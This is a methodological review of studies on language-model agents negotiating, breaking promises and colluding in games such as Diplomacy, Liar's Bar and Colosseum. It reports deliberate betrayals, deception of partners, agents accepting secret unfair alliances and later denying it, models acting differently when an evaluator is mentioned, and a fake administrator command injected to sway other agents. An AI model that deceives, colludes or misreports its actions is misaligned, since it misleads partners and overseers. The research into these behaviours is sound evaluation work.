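1. The first judge read France's messages, marked any promises and sorted them into four types: defence (such as a non-aggression pact), neutrality (staying out of a conflict), offence (a joint attack) and support (helping another power's unit).
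2. If it found several possible promises, the researchers kept the one it was most confident about.
3. The second judge compared that promise with France's next set of orders and decided whether France had kept it.

On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%, with the other two models in between. The rates differed much more between types of promise:

| Share of promises broken | Neutrality | Defence | Offence | Support |
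|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| **Qwen3** | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| **Mistral Small** | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| **Kimi K2** | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understood what they would give up by keeping each promise, and that they kept the easy ones and broke those that would have limited their freedom.

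A simpler explanation is inaction. An agent that forgets its promises and orders all its units to hold their positions will keep every promise not to attack and break every promise to attack or give support. Weaker models did hold very often. In a separate test with the basic prompt, Mistral Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time. The pattern in the table could therefore arise even if agents never weigh what they would gain or lose by keeping a promise.

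Gemini and Kimi K2 broke promises of joint attacks at almost the same rate, but Kimi K2 broke promises of neutrality and defence more than twice as often as Gemini. An agent usually has to act against its partner to break a promise of neutrality or defence, so these breaches are less likely to result from forgetting the promise or making a mistake. Kimi K2 also promised more joint attacks than Gemini, but that explains little of the gap between their overall rates of broken promises. With Gemini's mix, Kimi K2 would still have broken about 48% of its promises.

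### Are the broken promises betrayals?

Duffy and colleagues call the share of broken promises the "betrayal rate". The judges' instructions covered much more than betrayal in the ordinary sense, where a player chooses to break a promise that it could have kept and that its partner was relying on.

The first judge counted suggestions that begin with "Let's" or "We should" as promises, even though France has no agreement to break if it proposes a joint attack on Munich and Italy refuses. It also counted conditional offers, such as "If you leave Tyrolia, I'll leave Piedmont", which don't bind France if Italy stays in Tyrolia. The second judge's instructions had no place for the partner's reply and didn't mention checking whether the partner had met the condition.

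The second judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and an agent can fail to act by mistake. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. If a model still had no valid order after another try, the program ordered the unit to hold. The judge could therefore count a promise as broken when the agent had tried to support its ally but written the order wrongly.

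Invalid orders probably don't account for most of the broken support promises, because even a 14% rate of invalid orders is far below the 66 to 76% of support promises that the models broke. But the overall error rate may understate how often the models got orders to support an ally wrong. The prompt listed each unit's possible moves and the ways it could support the agent's own units, while the agent had to work out how to support another power's unit.

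An agent may also have forgotten a promise that it left out of its private note. The instructions warned agents that they wouldn't see the full conversation when they wrote their orders.

The judges themselves were not very consistent. Duffy and colleagues ran GPT-4o at three settings on the same 50 messages, and the results agreed 84% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck, was only 0.5:

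*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

A kappa of 0.5 with 84% agreement implies that chance alone would have produced about 68% agreement. All three judges were the same model, so they could agree because they made the same mistakes. Errors matter most where the reported rate of broken promises is low. If the judge wrongly marked one in ten kept promises as broken, an agent that kept every promise would appear to break 10% of them, about the rate reported for Gemini's neutrality promises.

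The method can also miss real betrayals, because it checks only the next set of orders. In one game, Kimi K2, playing France, told Italy in autumn 1906 to pull back two armies. In return, it offered peace and said it would move a French army to Tuscany. Italy complied. In spring 1908, three turns later, France ordered the army in Tuscany to attack Rome. Kimi K2 wrote in a private note that the move would disrupt Italy's position and prepare for further expansion. The attack was deliberate, but checking the autumn 1906 orders wouldn't have caught it.

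The agents' private notes could make the count more accurate. Agents had to write down whether they intended to carry out the moves they had agreed to, so an evaluator could separate promises an agent planned to break from those it meant to keep but didn't. The notes wouldn't settle every case, since an agent can change its mind while writing its orders, but they would be better evidence of intent than the orders alone.

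### Do agreements hold strong players back?

Duffy and colleagues also ran a channel ablation with their two highest-scoring models, OpenAI's o3 and Kimi K2. Their game score combines survival and conquest:

*game score = years survived + supply centres + years left if the model wins early*

If the years count from 1900, as the published scores suggest, a model that survives until 1925 with 12 centres scores 37. o3 scored 0.65 points more than Kimi K2 with messages, a difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.79), and 3.1 points more without them (p = 0.021).

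Duffy and colleagues noticed that other powers still rated o3 fairly well when it had a large army, whereas Kimi K2 was less popular. They suggested that o3's good relationships made it less likely to take territory from its allies. If so, removing the messages would have made o3 more likely to attack.

The gap could have narrowed for at least two other reasons. Messages may have helped Kimi K2, for example by letting it intimidate its neighbours, rather than holding o3 back. The other six powers may also have used messages to coordinate against whichever model was ahead. To distinguish these explanations, an evaluator would need each model's own score in both versions and a record of how often it spared an ally it could have attacked.

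The change in the gap may also be due to chance. Only one of the two results is statistically significant, but that doesn't mean they differ significantly from each other. The reported p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 and 2.4 points for the two results, and so about 2.8 points for the change between them. Chance alone would produce a change at least as large as the observed 2.45-point drop almost 40% of the time.

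In *SPIN-Bench*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a larger drop for another strong model, OpenAI's o1. They divided the seven powers among two to five agents and played each line-up once with negotiation and once without. The table shows how many supply centres the tested model held at the end, first without negotiation and then with it.

| Agents in the game | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
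| **Two** | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
| **Three** | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 | 6 → 13 |
| **Four** | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| **Five** | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 0 → 1 |

Each number comes from one game, so any single comparison is weak evidence. But o1 did worse with messages than without them in all four line-ups, and its total fell by about half, from 79 centres to 39. The other two models' totals rose slightly.

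In the four-agent game, 85% of o1's moves succeeded when it could negotiate, compared with 70% when it couldn't, and the success rate of its attacks rose from 44% to 83%. These results don't fit very well with Yao and colleagues' suggestion that intense negotiation disrupted o1's planning, which would be expected to make more of its orders fail.

o1's attack rate changed more clearly. Attacks made up 40% of its moves in that game without messages (64 of 161) and 16% with them (12 of 75). In another game, where Yao and colleagues analysed what the messages said, o1 sent about nine messages promoting peace for every one promoting conflict. No other model's ratio was higher than about three to one. o1's own messages may have made it less likely to attack, much as Duffy and colleagues suspected of o3.

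Rivals might also have united against o1, which was far ahead of the others in games without messages. But that can't easily explain the result of the two-agent game, where a single opponent controlled all the other powers.

The agents gave each other little military help, whatever they agreed in words. Across the 12 games with negotiation, the three tested models issued 1,424 orders to support their own attacks and only 42 to support another power's attack. Nine of the 42 succeeded. Agents can also cooperate by not attacking each other, which these figures don't measure.

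### Why 98% consistency doesn't mean honesty

Yao and colleagues also report that more than 98% of each model's messages matched its stated strategy, while the other study found that models broke a third to a half of their promises. These findings seem to conflict mainly because the two studies measured different things, though they also used different models.

In *SPIN-Bench*, a model wrote down its negotiation strategy before sending messages, and an AI judge then checked whether each message fitted that strategy. Suppose Italy writes that it will reassure France while preparing to take Marseilles, and then tells France, "Your southern border is safe." The message fits the strategy, even though Italy breaks its word if it attacks Marseilles on the same turn.

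Yao and colleagues compared agents' private plans with their messages, while Duffy and colleagues compared messages with orders. A skilled liar would score close to 100% on the first comparison and poorly on the second. An honest but clumsy agent could get the same scores, because it would mean what it said but then write the wrong orders.

In *SPIN-Bench*, other players accepted 67% of o1's proposals, compared with 37 to 48% for the other models. But the judge could treat a proposal as accepted if the recipient didn't object in its next message. A high acceptance rate is therefore evidence that the conversation was agreeable, but only weak evidence that anyone changed their orders.

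### Cicero won without cooperating much

Research on Cicero, a *Diplomacy* program that Meta introduced in 2022, had already shown a difference between playing well and cooperating well. Cicero combined a language model with a separate planning system and ranked among the top 10% of regular players in an online league. Journalists praised its negotiating skills. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether those skills explained its wins.

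In 24 games with two to four human players each, Cicero played the remaining powers and won 20. Its number of seats explains part of this, since copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. But Cicero also averaged more supply centres than the humans did with each of the seven powers.

To see how much the messages contributed, Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played all seven powers. Only three of the copies could send messages. In some games, these three could communicate normally. In others, only the parts of their messages about game actions got through. In the rest, the program replaced their messages with random ones from old games.

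Cicero gained only 0.2 more supply centres with the most successful kind of message than with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). It gained 2.8 more when playing France than when playing Russia. Cicero therefore won mainly because of its planning, at least against copies of itself. The difference between countries also suggests some caution about Duffy and colleagues' scores, since the model they evaluated always played France.

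The humans were better than Cicero at changing other people's minds. The researchers recorded each player's planned moves before the talking started, so they could see when a player adopted someone else's suggestion instead. Humans succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other humans, compared with 10.9% for Cicero.

Cicero also broke its commitments less often than people did. A program flagged a broken commitment in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans and in 1.5% of the messages humans sent each other. These are shares of all messages, including small talk and questions, so they can't be compared directly with the much higher figures of Duffy and colleagues, which are shares of promises. They are also rough, because only about half of the flagged cases were really broken commitments. Wongkamjan and colleagues add that a broken commitment may be an honest mistake rather than a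 lie.

The human players, however, suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero, twice the rate for messages from other people. A partner's reputation for honesty can therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour.

### Which messages go with success?

Messages may help players who use them well, even if they did little for Cicero. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) examined about 4,000 online games between people. A small language model labelled the messages for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologising and sharing information about other players.

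Players who used each tactic more tended to gain more supply centres that year. The correlation was highest for discussing moves (0.24), followed by building rapport (0.20). Even the higher figure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains, and it doesn't show that talking caused them, because a player who is doing well has more units to discuss and more neighbours who want a deal.

The researchers then gave three small models positions from 1,000 negotiations and had each write the next reply. The models' tactics differed from those of the human players, and all three had particular trouble matching how people share personal thoughts and offer reassurance. Training the models on messages from successful human players made their tactics more human-like. But the models never played a game, so we don't know whether the new tactics would have won them allies or territory.

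Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion between models more directly, by replaying one turn 20 times for each approach. Every other power began as Turkey's enemy, and Turkey had to improve its relationships using the approach being tested. Lies and sincere apologies worked more often than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Inserting a fake administrator's command into Turkey's messages worked in 31% of attempts, compared with 11% for lies.

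A success meant that another power raised its rating of Turkey by at least one step, for example from "enemy" to "unfriendly", even if it didn't help Turkey or stop attacking it. Mistral Small played all six other powers, and a stronger model might have ignored the fake command.

### Do newer models keep their word?

*Diplomacy* makes it hard to tell a broken promise from a botched order. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) avoids this problem by using simple games for three to five agents, where the model only has to name an action. The prompt includes the action the model has publicly announced and how many others have announced the same one, and the model then chooses what to do.

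On average, the nine models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. The rate was 63.9% for GPT-5, 56.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Poor map-reading can't explain these results. But the models hadn't made the announcements themselves, and a model may treat a line in its prompt differently from a promise it has just negotiated. The instructions also told the models to maximise their own outcome.

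In the conquest game of O'Neill and colleagues, agents negotiate their own deals. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 extracted the explicit commitments from each conversation and ignored vague assurances such as "I have your back". A program then checked the players' later actions against these commitments. This method is stricter than counting every "Let's" as a promise. The simpler map also makes botched orders less likely.

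The table compares human players, agents drawn at random from a pool of six models, and agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six. Each group played from the same 82 starting positions.

| | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Negotiations with deception | Promises kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Humans** | 73.5% | Not measured | 65.4% |
| **Mixed pool of models** | 94.0% | 20.2% | 70.2% |
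| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 96.0% | 31.2% | 77.7% |

The agents almost always reached a deal, and they kept their promises at least as often as people did. Only Gemini's lead over the humans was statistically significant. The difference between the humans and the mixed pool could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43).

Gemini kept more of its promises than the mixed pool but also deceived its partners more often. This is possible because a player can mislead a partner without breaking a promise. In one game, the agent playing Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted. It allied with both Blue and Green, then persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive the betrayal to keep Blue's support. On turn 17, Yellow turned on Blue and won.

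Changing the agents' instructions affected deception much more than promise-keeping. When O'Neill and colleagues encouraged agents to deceive, the share of negotiations with deception rose from 21% to 83%, but the share of promises kept fell only from 71% to 62%. An evaluator who counted only broken promises would have missed most of the increase in deception. The agents' win rate also rose, from 22.2% to 32.7%. One weakness of the deception figures is that they depend on GPT-5.2's reading of the agents' private reasoning.

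Players also deceive each other when there is no alliance to betray. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game for two players, 28% of the messages that losing players sent near the end of the game contained threats they couldn't carry out. Because there is no third player to ally against, friendly messages in that game are weak evidence of cooperation.

Alliances in the conquest game became more reliable when agents stayed with one partner. O'Neill and colleagues told some agents to choose an ally at the start and negotiate with that player every turn. These agents kept 77% of their promises, compared with 71% for the other agents, and deception fell from 21% of negotiations to 7%. Theory predicts more cooperation when players expect to need each other again, but the instruction to stick with one ally may also have encouraged loyalty directly. The agents given this instruction won 16.7% of their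 games, compared with 22.2% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

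## Did the cooperation emerge during play, or did the prompt supply it?

The prompt supplied at least some of the cooperation in most tests, and none of the main tests has ruled out training as another source. In 2024, Wu and colleagues removed direct suggestions to cooperate and still saw rival GPT-4 agents agree on numbers and prices, but the prompts contained subtler hints. Zeng and Rudzicz found that two models always refused a secret tool described as unfair but often accepted the same tool when the offer left out that description. *Colosseum* gave pairs of agents a private channel without suggesting a use for it, and the channel changed what the agents wrote more reliably than how they acted.

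### Where apparent emergence can come from

The simplest source is the prompt. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, two agents running Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource worth 2 points in total, and each paid its own bid:

*profit = 2 × own bid ÷ total bids − own bid*

If both agents bid 0.5, each earns 0.5 points, and neither can gain by changing its bid alone. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half the resource but earns 0.9. When prompted to maximise their profit for one round, the agents moved towards the selfish equilibrium. When prompted to maximise profit over many rounds, they changed their bids slowly, and the outcome depended on where they had started.

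The agents reached the cooperative outcome when the prompt explained how. Under the heading "Key Insight for Collaboration", the prompt pointed out that everyone would gain by bidding less. It advised the agents to signal with a low bid, match a low bid from the opponent and punish a high one. One agent cited the "Key Insight" in its reasoning when deciding to keep its bid at 0.1. The agents had no message channel, so the advice could only have come from the prompt.

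A second source of cooperation is a trained habit of being agreeable. A model may accept a proposal out of habit, whether or not it has worked out that the deal is good. In O'Neill and colleagues' conquest game, the agents almost always reached a deal, which fits this explanation.

A model may also recognise the game, because textbooks and news articles describe many of the games that researchers use, their solutions and how people tend to play them. Recognition can raise cooperation in a price-setting game if the model draws on accounts of rivals profiting from high prices. It can lower cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook answer is to betray.

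### What counted as spontaneous

Wu and colleagues made the first careful attempt to exclude all three sources. Their definition of spontaneous cooperation excluded cooperation that came from training and required agents to realise during play that cooperating benefits them.

The researchers followed wording rules that kept hints about cooperation and the type of situation out of the prompts. They then looked for signs of cooperation in the conversations, such as "I agree with the group's consensus", and compared results with and without communication.

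The published prompts follow the letter of these rules, but some of the wording still points towards cooperation. In the pricing game, the prompt invited each firm to talk with its rival about any topic "that could potentially maximize your profit" and encouraged it to ask questions. The prompt never mentioned fixing prices, but few other topics fit that description.

### The number-guessing game

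In the first game, 24 agents running a March 2023 version of GPT-4 tried to guess two-thirds of the group's average. They held zero to three rounds of group discussion before choosing their numbers. Wu and colleagues ran each version of the game 15 times.

The researchers measured cooperation by the variance of the chosen numbers, which is low when the numbers are close together. The variance fell as they added rounds of discussion. When they told the agents to cooperate, the variance fell to zero after a single round, and all 24 agents chose the same number in all 15 runs. When they told each agent that it didn't like to cooperate, the variance was much larger.

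The payment rule makes this weaker evidence of cooperation between rivals. Every winner received 100 credits, no matter how many agents won. If the group agreed on a number, an agent could secretly choose a lower one and win alone, but it would still receive only 100 credits, so it had nothing to gain by breaking the agreement. The agents' task was therefore more like choosing a place to meet than keeping an agreement with a rival.

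Variance is also a poor measure of success in this game:

| Numbers chosen | Variance | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| **All 24 agents choose 30** | 0 | 24 |
| **23 choose 30 and one chooses 20** | 4 | 1 |
| **12 choose 33 and 12 choose 66** | 272 | 12 |

In the second row, the target is about 19.7, so the agent that chose 20 beats everyone else. The variance is almost as low as when all 24 agents win, even though 23 of them lose here. Counting the winners would have measured more directly whether the discussion helped.

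Low variance can also occur without cooperation. When there was no discussion, GPT-4 most often chose 33, about two-thirds of 50. If all 24 copies had chosen 33, the variance would have been zero. In the textbook version of the game, where winners share the prize, purely selfish players who reason far enough ahead all choose a number at or near 0, which also gives a variance close to zero.

By contrast, the variance for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, fell after one round of discussion and then rose again. Wu and colleagues found that its agents discussed strategy in general terms without settling on a number, so some chose 33 and others 66. If this was a different form of cooperation, as they suggested, the variance did not capture it.

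### The pricing game and the evacuation

In the second game, the two competing firms were also GPT-4 agents. The competitive price, at which neither firm could gain by changing its price alone, was 6. The cartel price, which gave the highest joint profit, was 8. The prices settled at different levels depending on whether the firms could talk:

- Without messages, the firms began to raise their prices after about 200 rounds and settled around 7 by round 400.
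- With messages, they were discussing prices within the first 30 rounds and eventually came close to 8.
- When the researchers cut off the messages after round 400, prices over the next 200 rounds settled between 7 and 8.

All five runs without messages ended with prices above the competitive level, so the firms didn't need an explicit agreement to avoid a price war. With messages, they made explicit agreements that they hadn't been instructed to make. In round 20, for example, Firm 2 proposed that they explore different prices while keeping "a reasonable price difference", and Firm 1 agreed. The pricing game provides better evidence of emergent cooperation than the number game, because each firm could gain in the short run by undercutting the other.

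The test was less suited to showing whether the cooperation would last. Each run lasted at most 1,200 rounds. It ended early once the firms had kept their prices close together and between the competitive and cartel levels for 200 rounds, so a cartel that would have collapsed in the next round still counted as a success.

The third game provides much weaker evidence. One hundred agents tried to leave a room with three exits within 50 rounds, and Wu and colleagues ran each version five times. On average, 100 agents escaped when they could talk, 99.8 when they couldn't, and 99 when they could talk but had a selfish persona. The first two results differ by one agent out of 500. More agents had escaped after 30 rounds when they could talk than when they couldn't (92.2 vs. 88.4), but fewer had after 15 (48.8 vs. 51.2).

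The researchers counted sharing information about exits as cooperation. By the usual definition, this cooperation was prompted, because the researchers had told agents in the prompt that they could share their feelings or "which exit seems to be the best option for a quick escape".

### Does gradual change rule out prior knowledge?

Wu and colleagues argued that their agents learned to cooperate during play, because the cooperation developed gradually. They reasoned that agents that already had a cooperative mindset would have agreed on a number after one round of discussion, as agents told to cooperate did. Firms that already knew about cartels would have aimed for the best price from the start, but the firms in the study took about 200 rounds to reach it.

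The argument shows that the agents behaved differently from agents under orders, but it doesn't rule out prior knowledge. Even a firm that knew all about cartels would have had reasons to raise its price slowly. The prompt gave each firm the formula for its profit but not for demand, so neither could calculate that 8 was the best price. A firm that jumped to 8 while its rival stayed at 6 would also have lost customers.

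The prompt may also have slowed the firms' price changes, because it reminded them of their recent prices and earlier strategies before each decision, which would encourage small adjustments. The firms reached stable prices above the competitive level in about 400 rounds, compared with about 2,000 in earlier simulations with reinforcement learning. Those earlier programs started with no knowledge of markets. The language models may have been faster because they had some, although reinforcement learning is often slow for other reasons.

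Agreement can also grow gradually because the models were trained to be agreeable. Suppose 16 of the 24 players in the number game initially disagree with the most popular choice, and half of the dissenters switch to it in each round just to be agreeable. Eight dissenters remain after one round, four after two and two after three. The variance of the chosen numbers will usually fall each round, even if no player has realised that agreeing is to its advantage.

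The comparison with agents ordered to cooperate has another problem. The ordinary prompt mildly encouraged independence by telling agents that "you do not need to follow other's idea". The version with orders replaced this line with a request to cooperate and later added that the agents must cooperate. Some of the difference in speed may come from removing that line.

It is hard to rule out that the agents recognised the number game. Avoiding a few revealing terms doesn't disguise it, since "two-thirds of the average" is its best-known feature. Without discussion, GPT-4's choices resembled those of 61,140 *New York Times* readers who played the game in 2015, with peaks at 33 and several other numbers. A model trained on text about the game could produce similar choices, though Wu and colleagues saw the resemblance as a sign of human-like reasoning. They also got similar results after rewording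 some of their prompts, but a game is just as recognisable when it is reworded without changing its rules.

Changing the payoffs would be one way to test whether agents agree on a number out of insight or habit. If they agree because they realise that it increases their payoffs, they should do so less often when it doesn't. If they agree just as often, habit is the more likely cause.

### Offering agents a secret alliance

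Zeng and Rudzicz asked more narrowly whether an agent would accept a secret advantage that it could freely refuse. They offered agents one of two tools, a private message channel or a set of secret hints on how to play. An agent that accepted had to name a partner, and the tool became active only if the partner accepted an invitation.

Most of the offers were for *Liar's Bar*, the four-player bluffing game. The standard offer said the tool was unfair to other players and would help the agent fight them. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B (an open-weight model from 2024) and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 (from 2025), refused every offer.

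These decisions measure how willing an agent is to collude when someone proposes it. An agent that accepts has chosen its partner, so the cooperation is dynamic. But it is also prompted, even though the agent could have refused, because the offer gave the agent both the idea of an alliance and a reason to form one.

The need for the partner's consent also meant that willingness often didn't produce an alliance:

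| | Accepted the channel | Channel became active | Accepted the hints | Hints became active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 100% | 30% | 100% | 3% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 100% | 23% | 100% | 5% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 100% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose Claude as their partner, and Claude refused every invitation. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it named Claude 97% of the time. An evaluator who counted only accepted offers would conclude that GPT-4.1 almost always colluded, but one who counted only active alliances would conclude that it rarely did. Both counts are useful, but the count of active alliances depends heavily on which other models are playing.

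### How much did the wording matter?

Zeng and Rudzicz also wrote a neutral version of the offer. It still described a private tool that other players didn't know about, but no longer called the tool unfair or mentioned fighting or eliminating anyone. The table shows how often the two models that had refused, and four models from 2026, accepted each version.

| | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral |
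|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

If a model refuses to collude when the prompt says collusion is unfair, that is weak evidence that it will refuse in general, because someone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to mention that it was unfair.

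A general habit of accepting neutral offers can't easily explain the change. When the researchers offered two harmless tools, available to everyone, in similarly neutral wording, Qwen refused both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused one and accepted the other 37% of the time. Both models accepted the secret tools more often than the harmless ones. However, the harmless tools offered only analysis and general advice, so the models may have seen less use for them.

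The game rules in the prompt also told agents to maximise their survival and points. Without this instruction, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time, down from 100%, but still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. The eight open-weight models behaved as before. Some of GPT-4.1's and DeepSeek-R1's apparent willingness to collude was therefore a response to this instruction.

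Small differences in wording could reverse a model's decision. For the four newer models, the researchers wrote five versions of each prompt and made each offer ten times per version. When the prompt added that an outside evaluator could see the decision, Claude Opus 5 accepted the unfair channel 20% of the time across the five versions. The reported spread implies that it accepted all ten offers in one version and none in the other four. A test with only one version would have shown it either always accepting or always refusing.

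Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including when the evaluator couldn't see its decision. A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore cooperate less.

Asking agents afterwards whether they had joined an alliance is not a reliable check either. Zeng and Rudzicz asked models that had accepted a secret tool this question 456 times, and they denied it 72 times. Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it when the questioner could see only its public statement. It usually denied accepting harmless tools in the same situation, so these denials don't show that it was hiding collusion in particular.

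### What the allies did next

To see what agents did with the tools, Zeng and Rudzicz ran longer sequences of games with four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They repeated each condition with only three random seeds, and the games within a sequence influenced each other, so they described their significance tests as exploratory. None of the larger models played these games, so their willingness to accept a tool is weak evidence of how well they would use it.

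In *Liar's Bar*, the two allies' scores roughly tripled after they gained a message channel at game 20 of 50. When the same two players had no channel, their scores hardly changed over the same stretch of games, so experience alone probably doesn't explain the increase.

The evidence that the allies harmed the other two players is weaker. Those players scored less than in the matching games without a channel, but their average was already just as low before the allies could exchange a message (2.99 points before and 3.06 after).

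In the second game, *Cleanup*, four players collect apples, which stop growing unless someone cleans a polluted river, and a player can freeze a neighbour for five steps. When two players had a private channel, the other two players' average score fell from 5.54 to 0.32, while the allies averaged 5.87, slightly less than the 5.96 they earned in matching games without a channel. Collusion requires both a gain for the colluders and a loss for their victims. The message channel did not clearly produce both in either game, since only the colluders' gain was clear in *Liar's Bar*.

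It is also unclear how much of the plan the agents invented. Zeng and Rudzicz state that no prompt asked the allies in *Liar's Bar* to promise not to challenge each other. But the invitation they printed for the hints includes a commitment to "never challenge" the partner's plays, and they say the invitation to the message channel used the same structure. The invited agent may therefore have read about the pact before it sent its first message.

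The hints also included an instruction for both partners never to challenge each other. Games with hints show whether agents can follow a plan to collude, but not whether they would think of one.

### A private channel with no suggested use

*Colosseum* comes closer to testing collusion that nobody has suggested to the agents. Its agents are supposed to work together on tasks such as dividing up software jobs or scheduling hospital patients. In the control version, they all share one public channel. In the *unprompted* version, the researchers also give two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without telling them to collude or changing their task.

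The framework describes a possible conflict of loyalty with a weight λ:

*agent's objective = (1 − λ) × team's objective + λ × coalition's objective*

An agent with λ = 0 cares only about the team, and one with λ = 1 cares only about its coalition. Collusion is unprompted if the instructions set λ at 0 but the agents behave as if it were higher. Nobody can observe λ directly, so the researchers used two measures:

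- *Coalition advantage* compares how well the pair and the other agents chose. Each agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choice stayed the same. The advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's.
- A *judge score* from 0 to 5 rates how collusive the messages look. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 assigned the scores.

The researchers tested 19 models in an unprompted version and in one with instructions to maximise the pair's joint reward. The table shows how many models changed relative to the control version.

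| | Unprompted | Told to serve the coalition |
|---|---|---|
| **Coalition advantage rose** | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| **Judge score rose by at least 1 point** | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first result is weak evidence that most models collude when they get the chance. If the private channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise for 11 or more of the 19 models about a third of the time. The average rise was 0.31 (95% interval −0.52 to 1.19), which is consistent with no change.

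The judge scores rose more reliably, by 0.51 points on average (0.35 to 0.71), but that is a small change on this scale. On the simplest of the scale's three versions, a score of 2 means "mild coordination that could be normal cooperation". In one published message from the unprompted version, an agent acts as a good teammate would, claiming a task that suits it and suggesting that its partner take another so that they "avoid duplicates and cover more ground".

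Coalition advantage can also increase for innocent reasons. Two agents that use their channel to avoid choosing the same job may do better without taking anything from the others. To show disloyalty, an evaluator would also need evidence that the pair sacrificed some of the team's reward to increase its own.

The clearest result for a single model comes from GPT-4.1 mini, which the researchers ran 50 times in each version. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (0.07 to 4.30). They picked this model because it had already shown a large effect, which makes an exaggerated result more likely. They called the finding exploratory.

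*Colosseum* is a well-matched test of whether a private channel changes behaviour without an instruction to collude. It doesn't test whether agents choose their own allies, because the researchers decide who shares the channel. "Unprompted" means only that the instructions didn't tell the agents to collude, so the result could still reflect behaviour learned in training.

### The comparison a test needs

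To find out how much cooperation the prompt supplies, an evaluator can run the same game with four instructions that differ in a single sentence. For a tank battle between four rivals, they might be:

| Cooperation is | Sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|
| **Ordered** | You must form an alliance with another tank. |
| **Permitted** | You may form an alliance with another tank. |
| **Unmentioned** | You may write up to fifty words per message. |
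| **Discouraged** | You should not form an alliance with another tank. |

The third sentence keeps the prompt about the same length without suggesting an alliance. The map, models, payoffs, number of games and commands should also stay the same. All four versions therefore need a plain command for sending a message, because a command called "request cooperation", like the one in stage 6 of BattleAgentBench, would itself suggest cooperating. Each sentence also needs several paraphrases, since one wording can produce a misleading result.

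Existing tests cover only parts of this comparison. Wu and colleagues came closest with the number game. Their prompts told the agents to cooperate, did not mention cooperation, or discouraged it, but more than one sentence of the prompt changed between versions. *Colosseum* either did not mention collusion or told the pair to serve its coalition. Zeng and Rudzicz always offered an alliance and varied how they described it.

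Suppose agents form alliances in 90% of games when the prompt requires them, 70% when it permits them, 40% when it doesn't mention them and 10% when it discourages them. Permitting alliances then adds 30 percentage points compared with not mentioning them. The 40% rate is emergent in the sense that no instruction suggested alliances, but it could still come from a trained habit or from the agents recognising the game.

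The evaluator can test for habit by repeating the "unmentioned" version with payoffs that make alliances useless. If agents still form them in 35% of games, habit probably explains most of the 40%. If the figure falls to 5%, the agents are responding to what an alliance is worth. The evaluator can also invent new rules and give the game an unfamiliar setting, so that agents are less likely to recognize it.

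Asking models about their prior knowledge of a game is a weaker check. Zeng and Rudzicz asked their twelve original models to describe *Liar's Bar*, and none gave the rules used in the experiment. But a model with no knowledge of *Liar's Bar* may still have learned about Cheat, an old card game in which players also put cards face down and lie about them.

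## How can an evaluator tell that the messages did the work?

An evaluator can change one message, keep everything else in the game the same, and check whether the receiver acts differently. Weaker checks can mislead, because agents may ignore the messages they receive or coordinate without any. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained agents whose messages predicted their own moves but rarely changed those of other agents. Some of the groups that Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) tested in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* cooperated about half the time without exchanging messages.

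### Talking without listening

Lowe and colleagues distinguished two parts of communication:

- *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does.
- *Positive listening* means that a message changes what the receiver does.

A tank that announces "I'm going left" whenever it goes left shows positive signalling. If its teammate would have moved the same way without the message, there is no positive listening.

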